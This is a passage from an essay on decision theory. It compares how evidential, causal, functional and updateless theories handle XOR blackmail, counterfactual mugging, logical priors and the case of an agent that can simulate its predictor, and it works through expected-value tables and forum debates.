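2. She has termites, and she will not pay when she receives the letter.

The "XOR" in "XOR blackmail" is short for the logical term "exclusive or", which means that exactly one of two statements is true. The predictor is never wrong about what she will do, but he did not cause the termites and makes no threat, so the case isn't blackmail in the usual sense.

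If an EDT agent receives the letter, paying implies that she has no termites, so she values paying at −$1,000. Refusing implies that she has termites, so she values refusing at −$1,000,000 and therefore pays.

A CDT agent holds her probability of termites fixed at some value *q*. She expects to lose *q* × $1,000,000 if she refuses and $1,000 more if she pays, so she refuses. An FDT agent also refuses, but she compares what would happen under each output of her decision procedure, including whether the letter would arrive. Let *p* be the probability of termites before any letter comes.

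| Response to a letter | Termites | No termites | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 | *p* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000 |
| Refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing | *p* × $1,000,000 |

Refusing saves (1 − *p*) × $1,000 on average. *Cheating Death in Damascus* gives the saving as $1,000, because its formula subtracts the fee for a payer even if she has termites. This is a small error, since the predictor would not write to her in that case, and it doesn't affect the verdict.

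CDT and FDT agents who refuse to pay disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. Suppose a homeowner has refused and has termites. A CDT agent in her position would say that the letter would still have come and she would have been $1,000 poorer. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this implies an infallible predictor would have made a mistake. An FDT agent would say that she would have had termites but no letter.

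An EDT agent who could choose before the letter came would agree with both of them, because her policy on letters is no evidence about termites. If she expects to pay when a letter arrives, she should even spend up to (1 − *p*) × $1,000 on a filter that discards the predictor's mail. She would similarly pay not to see inside the box in Optional Newcomb.

The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. Soares suggests in the MIRI exchange that 51% accuracy could be enough if termites cost sufficiently more than the payment. With the sums above, whether an EDT agent pays also depends on *p*, the prior probability of termites. If *p* is 1% and the predictor is 99% accurate, an agent who has the letter thinks termites are 50% likely if she refuses and about 0.01% likely if she pays, so she pays. At 51% accuracy, the difference between those probabilities shrinks to about 0.08 percentage points. That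 is worth only $790 to her, less than the payment, so she refuses. But if *p* is 10%, she pays even when the predictor is only 51% accurate.

### Why self-knowledge does not help

The tickle defence, which can rescue EDT from the smoking lesion, doesn't help the homeowner. She may know all her desires and be 99% sure that she will pay, and therefore 99% sure that she has no termites. But refusing after receiving this letter would still mean that she has them, because knowing her desires doesn't remove the correlation the letter creates between termites and her action.

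Ratification also fails if she applies it with EDT's own calculation. Whether she is confident that she will pay or confident but not certain that she will refuse, paying looks $999,000 better than refusing, so paying passes the test and refusing fails. Distinguishing her decision from her act might help if the predictor foresaw only the decision, since failing to pay after deciding to pay would then be no sign of termites, but a perfect predictor would foresee that failure too.

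If the agent were certain she would not pay, she would give paying a probability of zero, so she could not condition on it and would refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares, following Joyce, reply that a theory of rational choice is not much use if someone else must first find the right act and convince the agent that she will perform it.

### The evidentialist's reply

The best defence of paying is that everyone who receives the letter and pays is free of termites, while everyone who receives it and refuses has them. Soares's correspondent in the MIRI exchange suggests that never paying is the best strategy at the start, but paying is best once the letter has come.

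Suppose 10,000 homeowners would pay, another 10,000 would refuse, and 1% of each group have termites. The predictor writes to the 9,900 payers without termites and the 100 refusers with them. Among those who get a letter, payers lose $1,000 each and refusers lose $1,000,000 each. But each group has 100 infested houses, and the average loss across the whole group is $10,990 for payers and $10,000 for refusers.

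An evidentialist who defends one-boxing by pointing to average winnings can't easily ignore those last two figures. She can reply that she already has a letter, so only other people with letters are in her position. Schwarz defended taking both transparent boxes in much the same way, and EDT agents also take both, so she is at least consistent. But payers with letters do well because, among payers, the predictor chose to write only to those whose houses were sound.

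Soares goes further and thinks that even with the letter in her hand, the agent should reason as if she doesn't yet know whether her situation is consistent. If she would refuse to pay, then "letter and no termites" cannot arise, and the predictor discovers this when he works out what she would do. Levinstein compares this to backward induction in game theory, where one reasons about a point in a game that rational players would never reach. Few people who reject FDT will accept the argument, but they don't need it to refuse. A CDT agent accepts that the letter has come and refuses because paying $1,000 won't change whether she has termites.

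### A warning light instead of a predictor

Isaacs and Levinstein think XOR blackmail supports Lewis's charge, but they wanted a case without an exotic predictor. They also found fault with two earlier attempts. A case by Arntzenius needs a predictor who foresees whether the agent's bets will win. A case by Ian Wells compares agents who have different beliefs about what they will do, so they don't face the same problem.

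In the case "Torture", kidnappers toss a fair coin in private. If it lands heads they will release John, and if it lands tails they will torture him. While he waits, a light flashes in each of two rounds. After heads, each flash has a 90% chance of being green and a 10% chance of being red, and after tails the chances are reversed. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that any later flash will be red however the coin landed. The kidnappers then erase his memory of the round. John is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red. He now sees a red light and doesn't know which round it is.

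If he is someone who doesn't pay, the light is 90% reliable and he has a 90% chance of torture. If he is someone who pays, this may be the second round and he may have rigged the light in the first round, so red is weaker evidence of tails. This is easiest to see by counting flashes for 1,000 prisoners whose coin landed heads and 1,000 whose coin landed tails.

| Response to red | Red flashes after heads | Red flashes after tails | Share of red flashes that precede torture |
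|---|---|---|---|
| Never pay | 200 | 1,800 | 90% |
| Always pay | 290 | 1,890 | 86.7% |

An EDT agent pays for the 3.3-point improvement, which is worth more than the $2 he could spend over two rounds as long as torture is worse for him than losing about $60. CDT and FDT agents keep their money because neither the act nor the output of their decision procedure affects the coin.

Exactly 1,000 of the 2,000 prisoners are tortured in either row. Paying only adds false alarms, so each alarm is weaker evidence of torture. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to a company that predicts a customer's migraines and, for an extra fee, also sends random warnings. EDT wouldn't recommend buying the random warnings, since they don't change the risk of a migraine. But a customer who has just received a warning would be glad to learn that she had bought them, because the warning might be random. Similarly,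 John pays now to get evidence that he paid earlier.

Payers suffer as much torture as anyone else and are poorer, so the argument from wealth doesn't support EDT here. John also lacks the excuse available in Optional Newcomb, since nothing he will decide later depends on the light. The tickle defence doesn't apply, because the evidence comes from his choice and not from the desires behind it. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that a ratification requirement would plausibly change EDT's verdict, but they distrust such requirements because some problems have no ratifiable act. For readers who think memory loss is itself a failure of rationality, they suggest replacing the two rounds with twins who are sure to choose alike.

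Their more serious caveat concerns how John should update when he doesn't know what time it is. On a minority view called the Relevance Limiting Thesis, when John sees red he learns only that he sees red at least once. Whether or not they pay, 59% of prisoners see red at least once, and 49.5% of all prisoners both see red and are tortured. John's chance of torture is then about 84% either way, so an EDT agent keeps his dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid the dispute by adding a second coin, which makes one of the two flashes bright and the other dim, so John never has the same experience twice. On all the major views about such updating, his chance of torture is then 86.7% if he pays and 90% if he doesn't.

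A similar uncertainty can arise in XOR blackmail. Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, observes that an agent simulated by a predictor cannot tell whether she is the real one, which makes her reasoning "more updateless". Suppose the predictor always runs one simulation in which the homeowner sees a letter, and 1% of houses have termites. If she counts real and simulated letters equally, the probability of termites is 0.5% if she pays and 2% if she refuses, so under EDT she still pays. If she instead updates only on seeing a letter at least once, the probability is 1% whether or not she pays, so she refuses.

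### Mechanical blackmail

Paying is useless in XOR blackmail and Torture, so CDT gets both right. Soares and Fallenstein also constructed a case in which paying does prevent the harm. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, called mechanical blackmail, a blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the agent. She has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each. Once she starts the program, only a $1,000 payment from the agent within 24 hours can stop it. She starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay, and the program then notifies the agent.

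CDT and EDT agents who receive the notice compare losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000, and pay. The blackmailer targets them because she can foresee this. Both would have paid beforehand to bind themselves to refuse. An FDT agent refuses for the same reason that she takes only one box in Newcomb's problem when both boxes are transparent. If she supposes that her decision procedure returns "refuse" on seeing the notice, she also supposes that the blackmailer foresaw this and never started the program.

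The case for refusing depends on the blackmailer hardly ever making a mistake. Suppose she always targets people who would pay and wrongly targets a refuser with probability *e*. A policy of paying costs $1,000 and a policy of refusing costs *e* × $1,000,000 on average, so refusing is better only if *e* is below 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an FDT agent refuses at an error rate of 0.09%, where refusing costs $900 on average. They then say that the agent pays at 0.011%, which must be a misprint for 0.11%, because refusing would cost only $110 at the printed rate and $1,100 at 0.11%.

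If a blackmailer predicts both payers and refusers with 99% accuracy, paying has an expected cost of $990 and refusing $10,000, so even an FDT agent pays. Refusing is better only above about 99.9% accuracy, compared with 50.05% for one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, because a wrongly targeted refuser loses a thousand times what a payer does. In Soares and Fallenstein's original version, the blackmailer demands $100 million and threatens a loss of $150 million, so refusing is better even if up to two thirds of refusers are wrongly targeted. FDT agents are therefore hard to blackmail when the demand is large relative to the threat, but not when it is small.

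An FDT agent who is blackmailed by mistake still refuses to pay if the error rate is low enough, even though she knows that the prediction was wrong and that paying $1,000 would save her $1,000,000. A two-boxer will think her refusal much worse than leaving $1,000 in a transparent box. Schwarz lists a similar blackmail story among the situations in which, on the usual view, it would be better to be irrational.

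### Retro blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein designed "retro blackmail" to prevent a CDT agent from solving the problem by rewriting its own code to refuse before anyone predicts it. A researcher has a copy of an artificial agent's original source code and may release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million. He releases it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. The agent can modify itself to refuse after he gets the code but before he decides.

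The agent would do well to take that chance, because the researcher could predict from its original code that it would do so, and would then leave it alone. But a CDT agent treats the researcher's prediction as something it can't influence. If he has predicted that it will modify itself, no virus is coming and the change is unnecessary. If he has predicted that it won't, the virus is coming, and an agent bound to refuse will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. So the CDT agent leaves itself unmodified and pays when the demand arrives. If it were sure that he had predicted no modification, it would give up $49 million to avoid being modified.

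Committing earlier does not help, because the prediction depends on code that has existed as long as the agent has. Choosing policies instead of acts makes a CDT agent refuse in the ordinary version, where its policy can still affect the prediction, but not in this one. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the agent must also treat the prediction as depending on the output of its own algorithm, as UDT and FDT agents do.

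An EDT agent pays if the virus is already running. But if it can modify itself first, it should do better than a CDT agent, because modifying itself is good evidence that the researcher foresaw the change and will not release the virus.

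## Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a predictor whom the agent knows to be honest. He tells her that he tossed a fair coin and it landed tails, and he asks her for $100. If it had landed heads, he would have given her $10,000, but only if he predicted that she would pay on tails. Her willingness to pay therefore helps her only in a situation that did not arise, whereas in mechanical blackmail a willingness to refuse helps the agent because the demand then hardly ever reaches her.

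| What she would do on tails | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Once the agent knows the coin landed tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth nothing.

Nesov rules out several easy reasons to pay. The agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed, so she had no chance to commit to paying beforehand. She will never meet the predictor again. Nesov also stipulates that the coin lands tails in nearly all branches of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome occurs somewhere. She therefore can't justify paying on the grounds that a copy of her is collecting the $10,000.

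The predictor doesn't have to be perfect for paying to be the better policy. If he foresees her response to tails with probability *p*, a policy of paying is worth *p* × $5,000 − $50 and refusing is worth (1 − *p*) × $5,000. Paying is better when *p* is above 0.505.

CDT and EDT agents refuse to pay. The CDT agent sees that paying causes nothing except the loss of $100. For the EDT agent, paying is good evidence that the predictor would have expected her to pay, but she gains nothing from that expectation when the coin lands tails. A UDT agent pays because she follows the policy that looked best under her prior, which gave heads and tails a 50% chance each.

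Whether an FDT agent pays depends on how she uses what she has learned. In FDT's published formula, "tails" is only an input to her decision procedure, as the sight of a full box was in the transparent problem. She therefore still gives heads a 50% weight, and she pays. She also pays if she chooses whole policies. But if she conditions on tails first, paying costs $100 and brings nothing in every world she still considers, so she refuses. An agent who follows timeless decision theory conditions this way and refuses here, although she takes one box when both are transparent.

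### No reward in the payer's own world

An agent who leaves the $1,000 in a transparent box still gets $1 million, and she can say that she probably wouldn't have found the million if her procedure had returned "both". A hitchhiker who pays the driver is alive. The agent who pays Nesov's predictor has lost $100 and gained nothing, and she would still have the money if her procedure had returned "refuse" on tails.

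Suppose 10,000 payers and 10,000 refusers play the game. About 5,000 of each see tails, and of these, the payers lose $100 each and the refusers lose nothing. In the transparent Newcomb problem, defenders of FDT can point out that people who would take both boxes hardly ever see a full one. They can't give a similar answer here, because the agent's policy doesn't affect how the coin lands. If the predictor is infallible, people who would take both boxes never see a full one, but about half of all refusers still see tails.

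So a person can consistently take one transparent box and refuse to pay here. To pay, she must give weight to a world she knows is not actual. Nesov asked his readers whether giving up $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit is "an example of winning". The usual appeal to wealth does not settle this, because payers are richer on average over both results of the toss, but everyone who is asked to pay and does so ends up $100 poorer.

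### Paying because one would have agreed to

An agent who knew about the game beforehand could sign a contract to lose $1,000 if she ever refused the predictor. CDT and EDT agents would both want this contract, provided the CDT agent could sign it early enough to affect the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument from prior commitment then applies. One commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* expresses the argument by saying that someone who wants to be the sort of person who does X in situation Y has to do X when Y arises.

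Another commenter answers that the coin has already landed and that paying does not raise the chance of getting $10,000. This reply is stronger here than in Newcomb's problem, where an agent who acts as if she had committed herself to one box usually finds a million dollars in it. In counterfactual mugging, acting as if she had committed herself to paying costs her $100. Similarly, a gambler may have good reason to buy a ticket before a draw but none to buy it once she knows it has lost.

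A third commenter describes a draw in which many people would pay for the losing ticket. A company sells 100 tickets at $100 each for a single $10,000 prize. None of the first 98 tickets wins, so the last two are worth $5,000 each when the company brings them to the agent's house. She is out, and her friend Bob buys one for her. It loses, and Bob asks for his $100. Several readers agree that she owes it to him. But she also wants to keep Bob's friendship and have him do her such favours again, and it isn't clear that he would have kept a winning ticket for himself if he had thought she wouldn't repay him. These motives, like gratitude in Parfit's hitchhiker, have to be removed before the story can bear on Nesov's case.

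Paying may also seem reasonable partly because the sum is small. Other commenters changed the stakes, so that on heads the predictor would have explained how to build a safe artificial intelligence, and on tails he asks the agent to murder 15 people. One said he would commit the murders. Another thought anyone in this position should conclude she had gone insane, and a third asked what she should do if she were sure she hadn't. The argument from prior commitment is the same at these stakes as at $100, which is a reason to be wary of it.

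### Cohesive decision theory

Defenders of CDT and EDT can say that the agent does badly because she cannot bind herself, not because of her theory. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne argued this in 2004 about a case called Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but if she accepts infinitely many pieces, she loses 10. Accepting any one piece makes her slightly better off, whatever she does about the others, so she accepts them all and ends up at −9. She would bind herself to stop after some finite number of pieces if she could.

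Meacham (2010) rejects the excuse in *Binding and Its Consequences*. An agent who can bind herself has extra options, so she faces a different problem, and good advice in that problem does not make up for bad advice in the original one. Meacham's cohesive decision theory does better without binding, because it recommends what the agent would have wanted to bind herself to do. The excuse would work if no theory could do better without binding.

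The theory ranks "comprehensive strategies", which assign an act to every combination of beliefs, desires and options that the agent might have. The value of a strategy *CS* is

CoEU(*CS*) = Σ *ic*(*w* : *CS*) × *iu*(*w*)

where the sum runs over all possible worlds *w*, *iu* is the agent's initial utility function, and *ic*(*w* : *CS*) is her initial probability of *w* on the supposition that she follows *CS*. She finds the best strategy and performs the act it prescribes for her present situation. Her evidence still matters, because a strategy can prescribe different acts for different beliefs. She needs no willpower and no earlier plan.

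The supposition that an agent follows a strategy can be evidential or causal, as in ordinary decision theory. If the coin is fair and the predictor reliable according to her initial probabilities, she pays the $100 on the evidential version. On the causal version, she pays only if following the strategy would affect the prediction, so she refuses if the predictor made his forecast before she was born.

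Several people have asked Meacham why an agent should choose acts that seem reasonable by her initial probabilities instead of her current ones. He replies that the question is circular if "reasonable" means whatever maximizes expected utility now. If they are asking why anyone should believe the theory, he answers that it deserves belief to the extent that its advice is intuitively correct. That answer works well for Satan's Apple but poorly for counterfactual mugging, where even Nesov grants that handing over the money seems absurd from the agent's current position.

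Meacham also admits that his theory has odd results in other cases. In one example, an alcoholic likes the atmosphere of her local bar but believes she will probably start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and stay sober, so cohesive decision theory recommends going despite that belief.

### The symmetric version

In a variant called the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, an agent who is asked to pay can also receive the reward. The predictor asks for $100 however the coin lands. He then pays $10,000 if he predicts that the agent would have paid had it landed the other way.

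| Policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |
| Pay on heads only | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay on tails only | $10,000 | −$100 |

Someone who always pays ends up $9,900 richer than someone who never pays, regardless of luck. Someone who never pays therefore cannot say that she did better in the actual world. Yet she can reach her policy by the same reasoning that seemed so sensible in Nesov's case, ignoring each time what would have happened if the coin had landed differently.

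It doesn't follow that she should pay Nesov's predictor. The symmetric case resembles the twin prisoner's dilemma, with her twin being the person she would have been if the coin had landed the other way. By Lewis's rule, an EDT agent pays if the chance that her two responses match is above 0.505, and she does so to get money in her own world. An FDT agent who conditions on the coin can pay for the same reason if she thinks the same reasoning determines both responses. Neither has to care about a world that isn't actual. If the predictor asks for different sums, such as $200 on tails and $100 on heads, it is less obvious that the two responses will match, but a UDT agent pays in either case without needing to know whether they do.

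The case refutes a simple principle behind many refusals to pay, that an agent may ignore everything about the branches she is not in. The predictor in her branch has acted on a fact about her: what she would have done in the other branch.

*The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* replaces the reward with a threat. The predictor tosses a coin, predicts what the agent would have done if it had landed the other way, seals the prediction in an envelope, and asks her for $1. If he predicted that she would have refused, he does $1 million worth of damage to her. The post presents this as a challenge to the view that an agent who makes an observation stops caring about the worlds where the observation came out differently. According to the researcher Scott Garrabrant, this view underlies every argument for expected utility.

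In the comments, one reader refuses to pay because the other result of the toss never happened. Another points out that the envelope exists, and that the predictor will have predicted the refusal from such a plainly stated policy. A third objects to the change from a bribe to a threat, because paying extortionists encourages more extortion while accepting bribes attracts more bribes. The post's author answers by stipulating that nobody will ever know and that the predictor will not return.

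### Which prior should bind her

UDT's verdict in the original case depends on a prior that gives the coin a 50% chance of landing heads. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a forum post from 2009, asks where this number comes from. The agent got it from the predictor's statement that the coin was fair, which she heard together with the result, so she never knew the rules without also knowing how the coin had landed. She has to construct the point of view from which paying is worth $4,950 afterwards.

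Whether paying is the better policy also depends on which other predictors the agent might meet. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* invents "No-mega", an equally honest predictor who offers no choice and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay the first predictor. Suppose the agent is about to open a box that releases No-mega with probability *p* and the first predictor otherwise. Paying has an expected value of (1 − *p*) × $4,950 and refusing has an expected value of *p* × $10,000, so paying is better only if *p* is below about 0.331. Another commenter gets a threshold of 9/29, or about 0.310, by treating the agent's loss as $1,000 instead of $100.

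An updateless agent cannot dismiss No-mega on the grounds that she has met the first predictor, because she is not supposed to set aside the worlds that this knowledge rules out. If No-mega would have rewarded her for refusing, that reward counts in her calculation just as the reward on heads does. A better reply to the objection, also from the comments, is that for every unseen predictor who rewards refusers there might equally be one who rewards payers. If the two are equally likely, they cancel out, and only the predictor who asks for money affects the result. This reply preserves the verdict by assuming something about which predictors are likely, and that assumption does not follow from the idea of choosing policies.

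Repeating the game shows what an updateless agent gives up. With a fresh coin every week, paying is easy to justify. After a year, a payer is behind only if all 52 coins landed tails, and a CDT agent would pay too if the predictor based his forecasts on her record. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes a predictor who instead returns each week with the same request about the same toss. The agent's prior still gives heads a 50% chance, so she pays every time for the same reason. By the end of the year she has paid $5,200 over a toss she knew from the start had landed tails. Judged by her prior, her policy is still excellent, because she would have received $520,000 if the coin had landed heads. Anyone who accepts the first payment but thinks the fifty-second is foolish has to explain how they differ.

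One explanation is that she cares somewhat about what happens in other branches, but less than about her own. If she values a dollar on heads at a fraction *c* of a dollar on tails, she pays $100 for a counterfactual $10,000 whenever *c* is above 0.01. At *c* = 0.5, she would refuse to pay $100 for a counterfactual $101, though a fully updateless agent would pay. This explanation treats the prior partly as a measure of how much she cares about each branch, which makes paying understandable. But it gives someone who does not care about branches that never happened no reason to pay, and it is hard to see why that indifference would be irrational.

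As with transparent boxes, an agent might suspect that she is a simulation, run after the coin landed heads. If she is, paying would earn the real agent $10,000. But UDT recommends paying even if she is sure that she is real.

Meacham prefers to interpret the "initial" probabilities in his theory as "ur-priors", the probabilities an agent ought to have if she had no evidence at all. He sees no good reason to use the first probabilities she ever had rather than, say, her last ones. Philosophers disagree about whether everyone ought to have the same ur-priors. If people can differ, two updateless agents might respond differently to the same predictor without either making a mistake. Meacham also suggests using the initial probabilities of an ideal person in the agent's situation. Another version of his theory uses the agent's current utilities and her present best estimate of what her initial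 probabilities were.

A real agent's early beliefs may leave out some possibilities. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, worry that early artificial general intelligences might rush into updateless policies to commit themselves before their rivals do, and later think of something that would have changed their minds. They call an agent closed-minded if it keeps to its plan regardless. They grant that such an agent is consistent over time, but call the approach clearly undesirable when the prior omits something important. An open-minded agent revises its prior to include the new possibility and re-evaluates its plan using the revised prior.

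Open-minded updatelessness helps an agent who had never conceived of predictors, since she can work out what probabilities her prior should have given them. But it doesn't help when she faces the same coin week after week. She always knew that a coin could land tails, so learning that it did is ordinary evidence, which even an open-minded updateless agent doesn't use to revise her prior.

### A digit of pi in place of the coin

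In logical counterfactual mugging, the predictor uses a distant digit of pi. He asks for $100 if the digit is even, and if it is odd he pays $10,000 provided that the agent would have paid on finding it even. Suppose it is even. A person who can't calculate it may reasonably give each answer a 50% chance, but there is no possible world in which the digit is odd and the predictor hands over the reward. (If he had picked the position of the digit at random, there would be other possible worlds with other digits, and the case would be the original one again.)

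*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a 2012 forum post, develops a version of the problem from an idea of Dai's. An artificial agent has to write a program that will face the predictor, and the agent receives whatever the program wins. The agent can't calculate the digit, but the program will be able to. The agent only has to decide whether the program pays when the digit is even. Choosing to pay amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If odd and even are equally likely, the agent should accept, so it writes a program that pays even if the program can calculate the digit as easily as 2 + 2.

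The same reasoning seems to apply to an agent that will later be able to calculate the digit itself. To stay consistent with what it would have written, it would need a fixed "logical prior", a set of probabilities for mathematical statements that no later proof can change. It would keep making sacrifices for the sake of worlds it has proved impossible. The post describes this conclusion as startling and raises the question of whether it can be avoided.

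One response is to deny that the problem makes sense. A commenter asks what the predictor does when the digit is odd. The predictor has to determine whether the agent would have paid if the digit had been even and she had checked it. But if she had checked it, she would have found that it was odd. He could run her program and tell it that the digit is even. That makes the question clear, but an agent who receives the request then has to wonder whether her own calculation has gone wrong.

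The best policy depends on whether the predictor lets the simulated program calculate the digit itself. If it does, a program that pays only when it finds an odd digit does better than one that always pays or one that always refuses. When the digit is odd, the simulated program pays, so the predictor hands over $10,000. When the digit is even, the program refuses to pay and loses nothing. If odd and even are equally likely, the expected payoff is $5,000, compared with $4,950 for a program that always pays.

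Another commenter proposes that the predictor should accept whichever conclusion has the shorter proof. Given the false assumption that the digit is even, one can prove anything, including that the agent pays and that she refuses. But if her program contains the explicit rule "pay when the digit is even", the proof that she pays is short, while the proof that she refuses has to include the calculation of the digit. The proposal gives odd results if the digit is easy to prove, since the agent then loses the reward through no fault of her program. One reply is that such a digit is not much like a coin toss, because the agent would have known the answer from the start and would never have wanted to commit to paying.

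A 2013 workshop produced a more detailed proposal. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes the difficulty. An agent too weak to calculate the digit should pay, and one to which the digit is as obvious as 1 = 1 should refuse, yet the weak agent would design a strong agent that pays. The proposed solution is for the strong agent to inherit a logical prior from its creators and ignore certain calculations when choosing its policy. It should still calculate the digit if offered a straightforward bet on it.

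To build such a prior, the agent gives weight to several sets of axioms, such as ordinary arithmetic plus "the billionth digit of pi is even" and ordinary arithmetic plus "the billionth digit of pi is odd". One of these must be inconsistent, but the contradiction takes a long time to find. The agent samples valid proofs at random from each set, with short proofs more likely than long ones, and considers those that establish how much utility running a given program would produce. The proportions among these proofs serve as its probabilities. It then runs the program with the highest expected utility. Because it chooses a program rather than an answer, it can choose one that calculates the digit and bets accordingly, or one that pays the predictor whatever the digit is. The verdict again depends on a suitable prior, and the procedure does not specify how much weight the creators should give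 to each set of axioms.

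## The agent that can simulate its predictor

With the logical coin, an agent loses a reward by acting on a digit it has calculated. The same trouble arises in Newcomb's problem if the agent has much more computing power than the predictor. Gary Drescher described this case, which forum writers call "agent simulates predictor", and Vladimir Slepnev wrote up a formal version in 2011.

The opaque box again holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected one-boxing and nothing otherwise. This predictor doesn't have enough computing power to run the agent's program. It knows the agent's decision theory and computing power, and uses high-level reasoning about them to predict what the agent will do. The agent follows UDT and can run the predictor's whole program.

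1. The agent runs the predictor and learns the forecast.
2. The forecast is now a proven fact, with a probability of 1 whichever act the agent supposes.
3. Taking both boxes therefore looks $1,000 better, so the agent takes both.
4. The predictor cannot carry out the first step, but it can see that an agent of this kind will take both boxes whatever the forecast turns out to be. It forecasts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty.

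The agent correctly calculates that the other box is empty and leaves with $1,000. An equally powerful agent that declined to use the forecast would get the million, as long as the predictor could tell that it would decline.

Extra computing power can hurt an agent in other games too. In *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a person and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. The person knows little about UDT except that it predicts people very well. She writes 9 because she expects the agent to foresee this and write 1, which it does.

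### Why choosing a policy is not enough

A UDT agent leaves the $1,000 when both boxes are transparent because it treats seeing a full box as an input to its policy. Here the agent deduces the prediction instead of seeing it, and UDT evaluates policies using everything the agent can deduce. Once the agent has proved that the box is empty, it evaluates every policy on the assumption that the box is empty.

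*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) points out that most theories of rational choice avoid the issue by assuming that an agent can carry out every relevant calculation. For an agent that calculates over time, thinking longer is a kind of updating, which Abram Demski calls a conceptual problem for UDT in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*. The obvious remedy is "logical updatelessness", in which the agent would choose its policy from a point of view that predates its calculations as well as its observations.

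Scott Garrabrant explains in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017) why logical updatelessness is hard. In the simple models where UDT works, the agent knows all of logic from the start, so it can choose a policy that its later selves follow without thinking. An agent that keeps learning logic becomes smarter after choosing its policy. It can't list in advance how to respond to every theorem it might prove, so it has to choose a complicated program and hand control to something it doesn't understand. Garrabrant compares this to people trying to direct an AI more powerful than they are.

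A design can also easily be updateless about the wrong thing. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes one that was updateless about which logical theory it was in, but not about the results of computations.

FDT does not settle the matter either, because its formula takes as given a map of which facts depend on the agent's procedure. The agent takes one box if the map still shows the forecast as depending on its procedure after it has calculated the forecast. Martín Soto (2024) argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that theories like FDT, by taking this map as given, never address how much an agent should learn before it decides.

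Causal decision theorists take both boxes anyway, so they won't see this as a trap. But some agree that the predictor's method matters. *A resource-bounded agent addresses the newcomb problem* (2010) argues that the usual arguments for taking one box and for taking both are incomplete, and that considering how the predictor makes his forecast supports a form of causal decision theory.

### Stronger axioms and shorter proofs

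*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* models the problem with agents that act on what they can prove. It distinguishes two ways a program can be stronger, by searching longer proofs or by reasoning from stronger axioms. The weaker axioms are those of ordinary arithmetic, and the stronger are the standard axioms of set theory, which also prove that ordinary arithmetic never leads to a false result.

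The agent takes one box if it has stronger axioms than the predictor but can search only proofs up to some length, while the predictor can search proofs in arithmetic of any length. The agent can quickly prove that the predictor will forecast one-boxing if and only if the agent one-boxes. It then looks for a proof that some act brings $1,001,000, finds none, and finds a proof that one-boxing brings $1,000,000.

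If the two exchange their methods, the agent fails. It can now trace the predictor's limited search and prove what the forecast is. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing, the agent will prove that two-boxing brings $1,001,000 and take both boxes. If the predictor forecasts two-boxing, the agent will prove that two-boxing brings $1,000, the best result left, and also take both boxes. This argument is short enough for the predictor to find, so the predictor leaves the box empty.

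One commenter defends the losing agent by arguing that its axioms don't prove the predictor's axioms consistent. The agent knows the forecast but not that the forecast is reliable, so perhaps it is right to take both boxes. The commenter still worries that the agent proves that one-boxing would bring nothing.

Searching longer for proofs does not help the agent here, even with an oracle, an imaginary device that reports at once whether any proof exists. Stronger axioms help, but only while the agent cannot calculate the forecast directly. If its search were long enough to reproduce the predictor's, it would fail again, so the successful version avoids Drescher's problem more than it solves it.

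Another repair is to have the agent act only on short proofs. Suppose the predictor can follow proofs of up to 1,000 steps, and simulating the predictor takes a million steps. An agent that stops at 1,000 steps can't finish the simulation, so it never learns the prediction. If a short proof shows that one-boxing yields $1,000,000, both the agent and the predictor can find it, and the agent gets the money. However, the limit has to suit the predictor, and a limit this low would make the agent miss profitable long proofs in other problems. An agent without a limit might prove that relying on any long proof will leave it with $1,000, but it also needs a rule for ignoring the long proofs it has already found.

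### Choosing a policy before thinking hard

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) proposes that the agent think briefly, choose a policy for using whatever it works out later, and only then think at length. The agent's beliefs come from a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. If the agent has *n* steps in total, it chooses its policy after *f*(*n*) steps, where *f*(*n*) is much smaller than *n*. For example, if *f*(*n*) is the base-2 logarithm of *n*, an agent with a million steps chooses its policy after about 20.

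Suppose the predictor has *g*(*n*) steps, fewer than *n*, so the agent can still calculate the forecast eventually. If *f*(*n*) is small enough compared with *g*(*n*), the agent chooses its policy before it knows the forecast, and the predictor has time to reproduce that choice. The best policy is then to one-box predictably. If the predictor fills the box whenever it thinks one-boxing is at least 95% likely, the agent can take both boxes slightly less than 5% of the time and earn almost $50 more on average. If the amount in the box is instead proportional to the predictor's confidence, the agent always takes one box.

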